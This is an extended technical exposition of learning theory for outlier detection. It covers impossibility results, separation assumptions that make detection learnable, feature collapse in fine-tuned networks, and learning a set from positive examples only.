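Garov and Chaudhuri also prove a bound for learners whose sample size is fixed in advance, using a VC dimension for domain spaces. A domain space shatters a set of points if, for every way of dividing the points into two groups, it contains a pair of inlier and outlier distributions such that, among these points, the inlier support includes exactly the first group and the outlier support exactly the second. The theorem applies to domain spaces that shatter arbitrarily large sets and in which a pair's membership depends only on its supports, so probability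 can be redistributed freely within each support. One example is the space of all pairs with disjoint supports.

Suppose the learner draws N inliers. Take 3N points that the hypothesis space shatters, spread the inliers evenly over 2N of them, chosen at random, and put the outliers on the other N. The sample contains at most N of the inlier points, and the learner cannot tell the remaining inlier points from the outlier points. These unseen points hold all the outliers and at least half of the inliers, so, as with the blurred photographs, the average error is at least min{π, (1 − π)/2}.

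| Outlier share π | Gap proof, π(1 − π) | No free lunch, min{π, (1 − π)/2} | Better trivial detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3% | 1.28% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 9% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 80% | 16% | 10% | 20% |

Up to π = 1/3, the no-free-lunch bound equals the error of accepting everything. Above that, the bound's factor of one half comes from using 2N inlier points. With 10N points, at least nine tenths of the inliers are missing from the sample, and the second term rises to 0.9 · (1 − π).

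### A refuted conjecture

A finite VC dimension is enough for learning in ordinary classification. Fang and colleagues conjectured that detection needs only one further condition. As Garov and Chaudhuri state the conjecture, detection is learnable if the family has a finite VC dimension and, for each pair, contains regions that come arbitrarily close to its lowest false-alarm rate and its lowest miss rate at once.

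The gap proof provides a counterexample to the conjecture because it uses only two kinds of pairs. One has uniform inliers and outliers at 2, and the other has inliers with a gap and a single outlier point inside it. The counterexample's family has one region for each point y in the interval from 0 to 1, which accepts the point 3 and the whole interval except y. (Garov and Chaudhuri leave out the point 3, which adds a false-alarm rate of ε.) This region makes no errors on the uniform pair or on any pair with its outliers at y. The VC dimension is 1, since no region rejects two points of the interval. Both conditions of the conjecture therefore hold, but the gap proof still applies, so every learner fails.

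A finite VC dimension helps in ordinary classification because a moderate number of labelled examples rules out all the bad regions. In the counterexample, each region accepts practically every inlier, so inliers rule out almost none of them, and only an outlier would show which point to leave out.

Fang and colleagues also use a stricter condition called compatibility, which requires a single region to come close to both minima for all pairs that share an inlier distribution. The counterexample does not meet this condition, because the outliers could be anywhere in the gap and each region leaves out only one point. It does meet the condition if outliers are allowed only at the centre of the gap, because each inlier distribution then occurs with one outlier distribution. The proof works as before.

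The VC dimension of domain spaces also fails as a criterion. The pairs in the gap proof have dimension 1, but only because every outlier distribution is a single point. Garov and Chaudhuri therefore also measure the inlier supports and the outlier supports separately, and find a space where both have dimension 1 and uniform learning still fails. In their example, the inliers are nearly uniform on the whole numbers from 1 to n, except for one missing number m, and every outlier equals m. The numbers above n share a small remaining probability, so m is the only number missing from the support. A learner that has seen fewer than half of the numbers from 1 to n cannot tell the missing number from the others it has not seen, and n can be larger than any sample size fixed in advance.

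### The worst-case objection

These proofs choose the pair of inlier and outlier distributions to exploit the learner's weaknesses, even making the gap between them too small for the learner to detect from its sample. Garov and Chaudhuri raise this objection themselves and propose analysing the average error over many pairs instead, which might give more positive results. They also concede that their theory, including its positive results for more restricted domain spaces, does not yet explain why detectors do well on varied benchmarks.

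The objection is reasonable, because the results do not imply that detection fails on any particular pair. For inliers on a line, consider a detector that accepts every input within 1/√n of one of its n training inliers. For any fixed pair with disjoint supports, both of its error rates shrink to zero as n grows, because the accepted region shrinks toward the support of P, which contains no outliers, while covering a growing share of the inliers. But it is hard to know when n is large enough. If the outliers sit in the middle of a gap of width 0.01, this detector needs 40,000 inliers to reject them, and if the width is 0.001, it needs four million. The learner cannot determine the width from its sample, which may not reveal the gap at all.

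Average-case analysis would still need an assumption. The no-free-lunch proof already averages over a random choice of which points carry the inliers. The gap proof also works as an average, because if y is chosen uniformly at random and the gap is cut around it, the average error is at least the smaller of π and 1 − π. Neither proof needs an adversary. A better result requires starting from a probability distribution over pairs in which such cases are rare, and that distribution is itself an assumption about outliers.

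Garov and Chaudhuri also suggest changing what counts as an error. An outlier that lies among many inliers, far from the boundary between two classes, may be easy to classify correctly, so accepting it could do little harm. Not counting it as an error would make the total error better reflect what a classifier's user cares about, but the total would no longer measure how well the detector recognises outliers.

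The worst case is closer to practice in some applications than in others. Fang and colleagues contrast benchmarks whose outliers differ from the inliers in both content and style, such as handwritten digits against CIFAR-10, with benchmarks where the two are similar, such as CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. In the second group, the distributions may overlap and the impossibility theorems may apply. They call it an open question when such outliers can be detected. In dermatology, an image of a carpet belongs to the first group. An unfamiliar skin disease belongs to the second, and the algorithms in the skin-cancer challenge rarely recognised such diseases.

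## Separation assumptions that make detection learnable

The impossibility proofs rely on outliers that no learner can detect from a finite sample, such as those in a gap far thinner than the spacing between training inliers. An assumption that excludes these pairs of inlier and outlier distributions from the domain space can make detection learnable. Garov and Chaudhuri analyze several such assumptions: a known distance between the inlier and outlier supports, a smooth density, and a convex inlier support. Their guarantees bound the false-alarm rate and the miss rate separately, so they hold for any outlier share π.

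### Accepting only what no outlier could produce

The algorithms share one general procedure. The learner considers every pair (P, Q) in the domain space whose inlier support contains the sample, and accepts an input only if it lies outside the outlier support of every such pair. The true pair is always among them because the sample came from its inlier distribution. The learner therefore never accepts an input from the true outlier support, so its miss rate is zero at any sample size.

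Suppose the inlier sample is three sensor readings, 1, 3 and 4. If the learner assumes only that inliers and outliers have disjoint supports, it accepts exactly those three values, because the inlier distribution might produce nothing else and any other value could be an outlier. If the inliers have a density, this detector has a false-alarm rate of 100% however many readings it collects. If the learner also assumes that outliers lie more than 0.5 from every possible inlier, it accepts the readings from 0.5 to 1.5 and from 2.5 to 4.5. If it instead assumes that the inlier support is convex, which for single readings means an interval, it accepts everything from 1 to 4.

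The assumption fixes the miss rate, and the learner can measure the false-alarm rate by building a region from some inliers and testing it on fresh ones. If the region rejects too many, the learner doubles the sample and tries again, using a stricter confidence level each round to keep the overall chance of stopping too early below δ. If the false-alarm rate shrinks to zero for every P in the space, the learner eventually stops. No one can know in advance when it will stop, so this gives only non-uniform learnability.

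### A known distance between the supports

Assume that the supports of the inlier distribution P and the outlier distribution Q lie more than τ apart and that the developer knows τ. A detector can then accept every input within τ of some training inlier and reject the rest, without accepting any outliers. It wrongly rejects inliers that lie further than τ from every training inlier, but for any fixed P, their share shrinks to zero as the training sample grows.

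This is a nearest-neighbour detector with threshold τ instead of the usual threshold calibrated on held-out inliers. Calibration controls the false-alarm rate but not the miss rate, while using τ controls only the miss rate. If the calibrated threshold is at most τ, it gives both guarantees, because the region it accepts then lies inside the balls of radius τ.

To fix the sample size in advance, the developer also needs a bound R on the diameter of the inlier support. The support then fits in a cube of side 2R. Cut this cube into small cubes of side τ/√n, where n is the number of dimensions. There are about

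M = (2√n · R/τ)ⁿ

of them, and the diagonal of each is exactly τ. One training inlier in a small cube is therefore enough for the detector to accept the whole cube.

Call a small cube important if P gives it a probability of at least ε/M. The unimportant cubes together hold less than ε of the inliers, so the false-alarm rate is at most ε once the sample has hit every important cube. A sample of N inliers misses a given important cube with probability at most (1 − ε/M)ᴺ, which is at most exp(−εN/M). There are at most M important cubes, so the chance of missing any of them is at most M · exp(−εN/M). This is no more than δ when

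N = (M/ε) · ln(M/δ)

Garov and Chaudhuri write ln(M/ε), but ln(M/δ) follows from their argument. With R = 1, τ = 0.5 and ε = δ = 0.05, the bound grows quickly with the dimension.

| Dimensions | Small cubes M | Inliers N |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 350 |
| 2 | 32 | 4,100 |
| 3 | 333 | 59,000 |
| 5 | 57,000 | 16 million |
| 10 | 1 × 10¹¹ | 6 × 10¹³ |

The bound can be tightened by dividing M by 2ⁿ, because a set of diameter R fits in a cube of side R. In ten dimensions, the tighter bound still requires about 44 billion inliers. The number of inliers needed grows exponentially with n for any algorithm. A ball of diameter R contains at least (R/2τ)ⁿ points that are pairwise more than τ apart, and any of them could hold inliers while the rest hold outliers. By the no-free-lunch argument, a learner needs at least about a third of that many inliers, which is more than three million for R = 1, τ =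 0.1 and n = 10.

Detection may be easier to learn on real data than the formula suggests, because the proof only needs the small cubes that the inlier support touches. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 dimensions, M has more than 7,000 digits at R/τ = 2. But if the images lie near a surface of a few dimensions, they touch only a tiny fraction of those cubes. A developer doesn't need to know the surface's dimension, because a test on held-out inliers shows whether the balls cover enough of P.

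Without the bound R, no sample size works for every pair. Points spaced 2τ apart along a line can be inliers or outliers in any combination, and an unbounded line has room for more of these points than any sample could cover. The ball rule still works non-uniformly, meaning that the sample size it needs depends on the pair. Fang and colleagues had shown that detection is learnable when the distance between inliers and outliers is known and both lie in a closed and bounded set. Garov and Chaudhuri need the bound only for the inliers.

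The rule fails when τ is too large. Suppose the developer sets τ = 0.5 but the outliers lie 0.3 from the nearest inliers. With a small sample, many outliers fall outside the balls. As the sample grows, the balls spread over the whole neighbourhood of the support, and the miss rate climbs to 100% even as the false-alarm rate improves. A small enough τ keeps the miss rate at zero but requires more inliers. Halving τ to 0.25 raises the bound in two dimensions from 4,100 inliers to about 20,000, and in ten dimensions it multiplies M by 1,024.

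### Disjoint supports with a smooth density

Outliers can come closer if one of the two densities cannot change abruptly. A density f is Hölder continuous with constants γ and C if

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C · |x − y|^γ

for all x and y. For γ = 1, this means that the slope never exceeds C. Garov and Chaudhuri combine this condition with disjoint supports and assume that the learner knows γ and C.

The first case is a smooth outlier density q. Because q is zero on the inlier support, it is at most C · r^γ within distance r of the support. The learner cuts a bounded region into cells of diagonal r and accepts every cell that contains a training inlier. If the inlier support has diameter below R, the accepted cells have total volume at most (2R)ⁿ, so the miss rate is at most (2R)ⁿ · C · r^γ. Shrinking r makes this bound arbitrarily small, but smaller cells need more training inliers to fill them.

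On a line with R = 1, C = 1 and γ = 1, a miss rate of at most 5% requires r = 0.025, which gives 80 cells. By the formula above, this takes about 11,800 inliers, compared with 350 at a known distance of 0.5. In two dimensions, the same miss rate requires about 14 million inliers.

The smoothness condition excludes the pairs that the gap proof relies on, because a single outlier point has no density and a smooth density cannot put all its probability in an arbitrarily narrow gap. On a line with γ = 1, a gap of width w can hold probability at most Cw²/4, the area of a triangle, so it can hold all the outliers only if it is at least 2/√C wide. For C = 10,000, that width is 0.02. The learner still has to know C, which plays much the same role as τ.

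If instead the inlier density is smooth, it must fall towards zero near the outliers. The learner counts the training inliers in each cell and accepts only cells that contain enough of them. A cell that touches the outlier support has an inlier density of at most C · r^γ throughout, so when r is small enough, its probability is less than a quarter of that of any important cell. The learner accepts a cell if its share of the training inliers exceeds twice the largest probability that a cell touching the outlier support can have. With high probability, this threshold separates the two kinds of cell, and the learner misses no outliers. In the one-dimensional example, this takes about 670,000 inliers. Smoothness therefore justifies a density threshold without assuming that outliers are uniform.

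Neither version requires a bound on the inlier support for non-uniform learning. The learner draws (2/ε) · ln(2/δ) inliers, or 148 when ε and δ are both 5%, and measures the distance from the first to the furthest of the others. A ball of that radius around the first inlier holds all but ε/2 of the inliers with probability at least 1 − δ/2, and the learner applies the cell rule inside it. The radius, and therefore the total sample size, depends on P. Uniform learning fails without a bound on the support, because any number of separate three-unit intervals on a line can hold smooth bumps of inliers or outliers in any combination.

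Garov and Chaudhuri write that most standard distributions, including the normal, beta and exponential, satisfy the smoothness condition for suitable parameters. However, a normal density is smooth but its support is the whole space, so no outlier distribution can have disjoint support. An exponential density jumps at zero, so it isn't continuous on the line. Smoothness also depends on the coordinates, as density does.

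### Convex inlier support

A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. If the inlier support is convex and disjoint from the outlier support, the general procedure accepts any point in the convex hull of the sample, which is the smallest convex set containing the sample. The learner needs no constant such as τ or C. On a line, the hull runs from the smallest training inlier to the largest, and 148 inliers are enough to keep the false-alarm rate at or below 5% with 95% confidence, whatever P is.

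A detector that flags points outside the convex hull of the training sample can fail in two dimensions, even when the inlier distribution P has convex support. For example, if P puts 99% of its probability uniformly on a circle and 1% uniformly on the disc inside it, its support is the whole disc. The hull of any finite sample is a polygon that touches the circle only at corners, so it contains at most 1% of the inlier probability. The false-alarm rate is therefore at least 99%, however large the sample is.

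No learner succeeds on all pairs with convex inlier supports. Garov and Chaudhuri adapt the gap proof by cutting a thin sliver off the disc and putting the outliers on the missing piece of the circle. They move the sliver's probability to a point outside the disc, which makes the support non-convex, but moving it to the centre instead keeps the support convex and fixes the argument.

If P has a density, the hull's false-alarm rate goes to zero as the training sample grows. Define the depth of a point as the smallest probability that P gives to any half-space containing it. A point lies in the hull exactly when every half-space that contains the point also contains a training inlier. Half-spaces in n dimensions have a VC dimension of n + 1, so for any λ > 0, a large enough sample very likely includes a point from every half-space with probability at least λ. The hull then contains every point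 of depth λ or more. The edge of a convex set has no volume, so a P with a density gives it no probability. Nearly every inlier therefore has positive depth, and the false-alarm rate goes to zero as λ does. In the circle example, 99% of the inliers have depth zero, because a half-plane can touch the disc at a single point.

The required sample size again cannot be bounded in advance, even if the diameter of the inlier support is known. For example, inliers can occupy any subset of many small discs spaced around a circle of fixed size. The convex hull of that subset does not overlap the other discs, so outliers can occupy them.

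In high dimensions, the hull can require a very large number of inliers even when P is well-behaved. Suppose P is uniform on an n-dimensional ball. Every point of the hull lies in at least one of the smaller balls whose diameters run from the centre to a training inlier. Each smaller ball has at most 2⁻ⁿ of the full volume, so the hull of N inliers contains at most a share N/2ⁿ of P. In 30 dimensions, a false-alarm rate of 5% requires at least a billion inliers.

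The convexity assumption is hard to believe for photographs. The midpoint between two skin images looks like a double exposure, which no clinic would collect. If the inliers form two clusters and the outliers lie between them, every outlier falls inside the convex hull and is accepted as an inlier.

| Assumption, besides disjoint supports | Inputs accepted | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
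|---|---|---|---|
| None | Training inliers only | No | No |
| Known distance τ | Within τ of a training inlier | Yes | If the inlier support has a known bound |
| Smooth outlier density | Cells with a training inlier | Yes | If the inlier support has a known bound |
| Smooth inlier density | Cells with many training inliers | Yes | If the inlier support has a known bound |
| Convex inlier support | Convex hull | Only on a line | Only on a line |
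| Convex inlier support, inlier density | Convex hull | Yes | Only on a line |

Garov and Chaudhuri add a case in which very few inliers suffice. It requires that the inlier supports in the domain space have a VC dimension of 1 and that one of them never contains outliers under any pair. For example, a sensor's normal readings might run from 0 up to an unknown maximum of at least 1, with outliers always above that maximum. The learner accepts everything up to its largest training reading or 1, whichever is higher. It needs (1/ε) · ln(1/δ) inliers, or 60 when ε and δ are both 5%. The domain space with one missing whole number also has inlier supports of dimension 1, but every number is an outlier under some pair, so the learner can't safely accept any number before seeing data.

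When inliers have class labels and their support is disjoint from that of the outliers, a learner can train a detector and a classifier separately and apply the classifier to whatever the detector accepts. If the supports overlap, this combination can be suboptimal. Suppose two equally common classes and the outliers all follow the same distribution, and 40% of inputs are outliers. The best detector accepts everything, since most inputs are inliers. The classifier then mislabels half of the inliers, so the total error is 70%, while rejecting everything would give an error of 60%.

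### Finite input spaces and known inlier distributions

Fang and colleagues look for conditions on the family of regions as well as on the distributions. Suppose the number of possible inputs is finite, the family contains the region that accepts everything, and for each input, the family contains a region that rejects it. Then detection is learnable for all disjoint pairs exactly when the family contains every possible region, except perhaps the one that rejects everything. The family must be this large because P and Q could divide the inputs in any way, and the learner needs a region that matches the division.

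If the input space is finite and inliers and outliers never overlap, a learner can succeed by accepting only the inputs it has seen. With K possible inputs, its average false-alarm rate after N inliers is at most K/(2.7N), and it never accepts an outlier. Every digital image format has a finite number of inputs, but the guarantee is very weak in practice because there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images of the size used in CIFAR-10. The same condition applies to fully connected neural networks. Fang and colleagues prove that some network is large enough to make detection learnable for all disjoint pairs if and only if the input space is finite.

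If the input space is bounded and the domain space contains only finitely many inlier distributions, detection is learnable exactly when the family meets the compatibility condition, which requires one near-optimal region for each inlier distribution P. The learner identifies P from its sample and returns the matching region. For example, one camera might produce inliers with a brightness between 0.2 and 0.4 and another between 0.6 and 0.8. If outliers always fall outside the range of the camera in use, a single inlier is enough to tell which range to accept. The excess error can shrink almost as fast as 1/√N.

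Fang and colleagues justify this setting by noting that researchers build detectors on a finite number of data sets, such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. That is true of benchmarks, but a hospital's photographs follow a distribution outside that finite set. Learnability also depends mostly on compatibility, because it restricts Q. Without the limit to finitely many inlier distributions, however, learning can fail even when compatibility holds, as in the gap example with outliers only at the centre.

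Their third condition limits how concentrated the distributions can be. It requires that an equal mixture of P and Q has a density between 1/b and b relative to a known reference measure µ with finite total volume. If the family has a finite VC dimension and contains an error-free region for every pair, detection is learnable, and a matching result holds for AUROC. A minimum-volume argument shows why. Let the learner return the region with the smallest µ among those that accept all its training inliers. The true inlier region also accepts them, so the learner's region is no larger. Any volume it wrongly includes is then at most the volume it wrongly leaves out, and the density limits convert volumes into probabilities:

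miss rate ≤ b² · false-alarm rate

With b = 2, a false-alarm rate of 1% guarantees a miss rate of at most 4%. The gap proof does not apply because outliers at a single point violate the upper limit on the density. The lower limit is also a strong requirement, because P and Q must together cover the entire support of µ. The artificial outliers used by density methods have a guarantee here because real outliers must spread over all of the support that inliers don't occupy.

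### What inliers can check

Developers cannot use inliers to confirm these assumptions or calculate τ, because inliers look the same wherever the outliers lie. Once developers have chosen τ, they can use held-out inliers to check whether the training sample is large enough, because the distances from these points to their nearest training inliers give the ball rule's false-alarm rate.

Inliers can refute some of the assumptions about P. If two training inliers are further apart than R, the bound on the diameter is false. On a line, a density with slope at most C never exceeds √C, so if 10% of a large sample falls in an interval of width 0.01, C must be greater than 1. Inliers cannot refute the assumption that the support is convex, because any P can be mixed with a small amount of the uniform distribution on the convex hull of its support. The mixture has convex support but looks exactly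 like P unless the sample is large enough to include points from the uniform part.

A related assumption for neural networks can be partly checked. Seleznova and colleagues find the subspace containing the inliers' features under a feature map, such as the network's gradients. They prove that any input with a feature component outside this subspace is an outlier, provided the map is continuous at that input. The guarantee can tolerate estimation error. For example, if the estimated covariance of the features is off by 5% of its smallest non-zero eigenvalue, an input is still certain to be an outlier when more than about 10.5% of its squared feature length falls outside the estimated subspace.

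The method can certify that an input outside the subspace is an outlier, but an input inside it may also be an outlier. If the inliers' features fill the whole space, the method cannot certify any input as an outlier. A developer can check on inliers that their features occupy few dimensions, but whether the outliers' features fall outside those dimensions depends on Q.

### How training can remove the separation

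Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that a distance between inliers and outliers is plausible in the features of a suitably trained network. The training matters because a detector that measures distance in feature space can only use the differences that the network has kept, even between images as different as a carpet and a patch of skin. That is why the features of dogs were mixed in with those of cats in the small network that Li and colleagues trained.

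A linear example shows how this loss of separation can happen. Let x₁ distinguish two classes, and let x₂ be 0 for every inlier and 10 for every outlier. The network computes one feature, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Since x₂ is 0 throughout training, the classification loss never changes w₂. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, shrinks w₂ at every step. At a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay of 0.0005, w₂ falls to 0.7% of its initial value after 100,000 steps. The gap of 10 between the supports in the input becomes a gap of 0.07 times the initial w₂ in the feature, so an outlier with a typical x₁ has almost the same feature value as the inliers.

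Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, argue that this happens whenever all the training images are of one kind, such as X-rays or satellite photographs. They call such a kind a domain, which has nothing to do with the domain space above. They split an input into class features and domain features that are independent of each other, and assume that training finds a representation z which minimises

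I(x; z) − β · I(z; y)

where y is the class label and I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The first term penalises everything z retains about the input, and the second rewards what helps to predict the class. Domain features add to the first term and contribute nothing to the second, so the best z contains no information about them.

The theorem is weaker than the paper's word "inevitable" implies. The mutual information is averaged over the training distribution, which contains no foreign domains. A representation that ignores domain features among X-rays but maps every other image to a distant point would also satisfy the theorem, and it would separate X-rays from other images perfectly. The training objective therefore doesn't reward preserving this separation, but the theorem doesn't show that training must destroy it. Real training also optimizes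 this objective only approximately.

Yang and colleagues tested how much separation remains in practice on 11 single-domain data sets, including tissue slides, satellite images, playing cards and yoga poses. They held out a third of the classes in each as outliers from the same domain, and used eight collections, including handwritten digits, house numbers and chest X-rays, as outliers from other domains. They repeated each experiment with five random choices of held-out classes. The table gives average miss rates at a 5% false-alarm rate for ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on each data set. The averages exclude the rock photographs.

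| Detector | Held-out classes, same domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 61.8% | 38.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 59.9% | 16.2% |
| Nearest neighbours, fine-tuned features | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| Nearest neighbours, pretrained features | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| Filter on pretrained features, then nearest neighbours | 64.3% | 2.5% |

The pretrained features come from DINOv2, an image model trained without labels on a wide variety of images. They separate the other domains from the training data almost perfectly but do badly on unfamiliar classes from the same domain. The filter measures how far an image's DINOv2 features lie from those of the training images. It rejects the image if this distance is greater than it is for 99% of the training images, and otherwise passes it to a detector that uses the fine-tuned network.

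The fine-tuned features have lost some separation, though not all of it. On slides of colon tissue, softmax confidence missed 53.0% of the outliers from other domains, while Mahalanobis distance on the same network missed 12.5%. The 53.0% is an average over all eight outlier collections, but the abstract gives it as the rate for handwritten digits, which was 38.2%. Yang and colleagues also stress that one score, ReAct, missed 41.0% of chest X-rays on this data set, but ReAct was the worst of six scores, and softmax confidence missed only 3.3%. They acknowledge that their experiments do not measure mutual information directly.

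Filtering also depends on how uniform the inliers are. The rock collection contains unusual images, such as one of a marble countertop, which raised the filter's distance threshold to 1.78, compared with 0.47 for the colon slides. The filter combined with nearest neighbours then missed 52.5% of outliers from other domains. Lowering the threshold so that only 98% of the training images passed reduced this to 27.9%.

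The same group's later work, *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026), describes the loss geometrically. It reports the effective rank of a ResNet-50's 2,048 features, which equals k when the variance is spread evenly over k directions. On six of eight single-domain data sets, the effective rank was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of classes, so the features varied in little more than the directions that separate the classes. For household waste and rocks, whose classes are visually varied, the ratios were about 13 and 62.

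By the theorem on distance scores, inliers and outliers get similar scores when the features of both lie close to this small subspace. The weak point is the condition on the outliers. Outliers with features far outside the subspace are easy to detect because inliers vary little there. On the six collapsed data sets, outliers had more of their feature length outside the subspace than inliers in 28 of 30 runs. The separation had shrunk but not vanished, which fits the success of Mahalanobis distance in the earlier experiments.

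To restore it, they trained the network to predict both the class and the part of DINOv2's features that does not separate the classes. The effective rank rose in 39 of 40 runs, and on the colon slides it rose from 5.2 to 12.1. Miss rates on other domains fell by 11.6 points for Mahalanobis distance and 12.9 points for nearest neighbours, with no loss of classification accuracy. Starting from DINOv2's own weights was not enough, because fine-tuning on one domain lowered the effective rank again and the miss rate tended to rise.

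These repairs bring in knowledge from outside the inlier sample, because DINOv2 learned from millions of images which differences between pictures tend to matter. For a detector that relies on feature distance, the value of τ therefore depends on the network as much as on the data. A developer who retrains the classifier has to justify τ again, even if the photographs and the outliers have not changed.

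## Learning a class from positive examples only

A developer who cannot specify a distance between inliers and outliers may still know the shape of the inlier region. For example, a gearbox may run normally whenever its temperature and vibration each stay between two unknown limits. The developer then assumes that the inlier region belongs to a known class of sets, here rectangles, and that every outlier falls outside the region. Learning theorists have studied this problem since the 1980s as "learning from positive examples only".

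One set in the class, the target, is the true inlier region. All inliers lie in the target and all outliers lie outside it, but P and Q are otherwise arbitrary. The inliers need not fill the target, so a part of it with no training data may still be normal. The learner knows the class, draws N inliers and returns an acceptance region. The class is learnable if some N, fixed in advance, gives a total error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ for every target, every P and Q, and every outlier share π below 1. This literature calls inliers "positive", so its "false positives" are missed outliers, not false alarms.

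### The closure rule

In 1987, Balas Natarajan studied a stricter model, called the one-sided-error model, in which the learner may reject inliers but must never accept an outlier. A learner can meet this requirement with the closure rule, which accepts exactly the inputs in the closure of the sample. The closure is the intersection of all consistent sets, meaning the sets in the class that contain every inlier in the sample.

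This rule never accepts an outlier, for any sample size and any P and Q. The target contains every inlier, so it is consistent with the sample. The closure is the intersection of all consistent hypotheses, and the target is one of them, so the closure lies inside the target. Outliers lie outside the target, so they also lie outside the closure.

No larger region has the same guarantee, because for any x outside the closure, some consistent set excludes x. That set could be the target, and every outlier could equal x. The closure rule therefore follows the same principle as Garov and Chaudhuri's algorithms, which accept a point only if it cannot be an outlier.

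Consistency with the sample is not enough. If the class contains the set of all inputs, that set is consistent with every sample, but a learner that returns it misses every outlier. In ordinary classification, labelled outliers rule this set out.

### Rectangles

For rectangles with sides parallel to the axes, the closure is the bounding box of the sample, because every rectangle that contains the sample also contains its bounding box. The box contains no outliers, so only its false-alarm rate needs a bound.

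Take the target rectangle and slide its left side inward until the strip it has swept holds a share ε/4 of the inliers. Do the same for the other three sides. If the sample has a point in each strip, the bounding box reaches into all four, and the inliers it leaves out lie within the strips. The false-alarm rate is then at most 4 · ε/4 = ε. A sample of N inliers misses a given strip with probability (1 − ε/4)ᴺ, which is at most exp(−εN/4), so it misses at least one of the four with probability at most 4 · exp(−εN/4). This is no more than δ when

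N = (4/ε) · ln(4/δ)

With ε and δ both at 5%, 351 inliers are enough.

In d dimensions the box has 2d sides, and the same argument gives (2d/ε) · ln(2d/δ). Ten sensors need about 2,400 inliers, far fewer than the bound for a known separation distance requires. The number is smaller because we assume the target is a box, which can be wrong. Suppose the gearbox normally runs hotter under a heavier load. Its normal readings then lie along a diagonal band, and the bounding box also accepts a gearbox that overheats while idle. The learner can't detect this error from the empty corner in the training data, because the model allows parts of the target to contain no inliers.

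For photographs, the box would record the darkest and brightest value of each pixel among the training images. About 1.4 million inliers would be enough for the guarantee to hold on CIFAR-10-sized images. But in a collection that large and varied, nearly every pixel takes nearly every value, so the box would accept almost any image, including one of a carpet.

### Half-planes

Suppose instead that the inliers lie on one side of an unknown straight line. No number of inlier examples is enough to learn half-planes, even though their VC dimension is 3, lower than the 4 of rectangles. With labelled data from both sides, a few thousand examples are enough for 5% error with 95% confidence.

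To see why, suppose 2N + 1 points lie on a circle. One of them, chosen at random, holds all the outliers, and the inliers are spread evenly over the other 2N. A straight line can separate any one of these points from the rest, so some half-plane contains all the inliers and none of the outliers. The learner draws N inliers, which leaves at least N + 1 points unseen, and the outliers are equally likely to be at any of them.

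At least half of the inliers are also among the unseen points, so Garov and Chaudhuri's no-free-lunch argument applies, and the average total error is at least min{π, (1 − π)/2}. This bound holds even if the learner can return any region, not only a half-plane.

The closure of a sample under half-planes is its convex hull, so the closure rule fails here by raising false alarms on inliers outside the hull, as shown in the section on separation assumptions.

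Rectangles don't have this problem because the directions of their sides are known. A rectangle is the intersection of four half-planes, and the learner only has to find how far out each side lies. When the direction of the boundary is unknown, outliers can lie undetected beyond any part of it.

### Which classes are learnable

A class is learnable from inliers alone exactly when the collection of all finite intersections of its members has finite VC dimension. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) recount in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* that Mihály Geréb-Graus proved this in a 1989 thesis and that it has since become a textbook exercise.

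| Class | VC dimension | Closure of a sample | VC dimension of finite intersections | Learnable from inliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-lines in either direction | 2 | Interval from smallest to largest | 2 | Yes |
| Rectangles with sides parallel to the axes | 4 | Bounding box | 4 | Yes |
| Half-planes | 3 | Convex hull | Infinite | No |
| Discs of any size | 3 | Convex hull | Infinite | No |

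One direction of the proof uses the closure rule, which returns a set from the larger class that contains the whole sample. If the larger class has VC dimension V and N is at least on the order of (V · ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε, then with probability at least 1 − δ every such set contains all but a fraction ε of the inliers.

Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025), in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, prove the other direction by turning a learner for the class into a learner for its intersections. Suppose the class is half-planes and the inliers come from a polygon, the intersection of k half-planes. The region outside the polygon can be divided into k pieces by assigning each point to the first half-plane that excludes it. If all the outliers came from one piece, the target could be the single half-plane that excludes that piece, so the learner would have to reject nearly all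 of the piece. The learner is trained only on inliers, which are the same whichever piece the outliers come from, so it must reject nearly all of every piece and has therefore learned the polygon.

This learner's sample size does not depend on k. But learning a polygon with k sides takes more and more examples as k grows, even with labelled data from inside and outside the polygon, so no such learner can exist. Lee and colleagues require higher confidence from the learner as k grows, which would let its sample size grow too, but averaging the error over the pieces avoids this. The result holds even if the learner knows that at least half of all inputs are inliers. Lee and colleagues conclude that almost no interesting class is learnable in this way.

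### Learners that must return a member of the class

The closure often lies outside the class. The closure for half-planes, for example, is a convex hull. This is a problem when the equipment that runs the detector supports only rules of one form. A learner that always returns a member of the class is called proper. Requiring a learner to be proper does not change which classes are learnable in ordinary classification, but it does when only inliers are available.

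The smallest example has three possible inputs, 0, 1 and 2, and a class of two sets, {0, 1} and {0, 2}. If every inlier equals 0, a free learner returns {0} and makes no errors. A proper learner must return one of the two sets in the class, so it also accepts either 1 or 2, and all the outliers may be at that input.

Natarajan had shown that proper learners with one-sided error succeed exactly when the class has finite VC dimension and contains the closure of every sample that fits inside one of its members. The closure of a sample is the intersection of all members that contain it. The second condition is necessary because a learner that never accepts an outlier must stay within the closure, and the only member that does so while containing the whole sample is the closure itself. Natarajan conjectured that a proper learner exists under the same condition, and only then, when occasional misses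 are allowed.

Ben-David and colleagues refuted the conjecture with a class of sets of whole numbers containing {1}, {2} and every set {1, 2, i} with i at least 3. Suppose a large sample contains only 1s and 2s, with many of each. The target must be {1, 2, i} for some i that is rare or absent among the inliers. The closure, {1, 2}, is not in the class, so a proper learner must accept some third number. If it always adds 7, it misses every outlier when all outliers equal 7. If it instead draws the third number at random from 1,000 candidates, its average miss rate is at most 0.1% for any outlier distribution Q, and the probability that its miss rate exceeds 5% is at most 2%.

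They call the general condition uniform exterior separability. For every η above 0, there must be a single length M such that every possible sample has a list of M consistent members of the class in which each point outside the closure belongs to at most a fraction η of the list. In the example, a list of 20 members with different third numbers works for η = 5%. In the class with {0, 1} and {0, 2}, the condition fails because either 1 or 2 belongs to at least half of any list.

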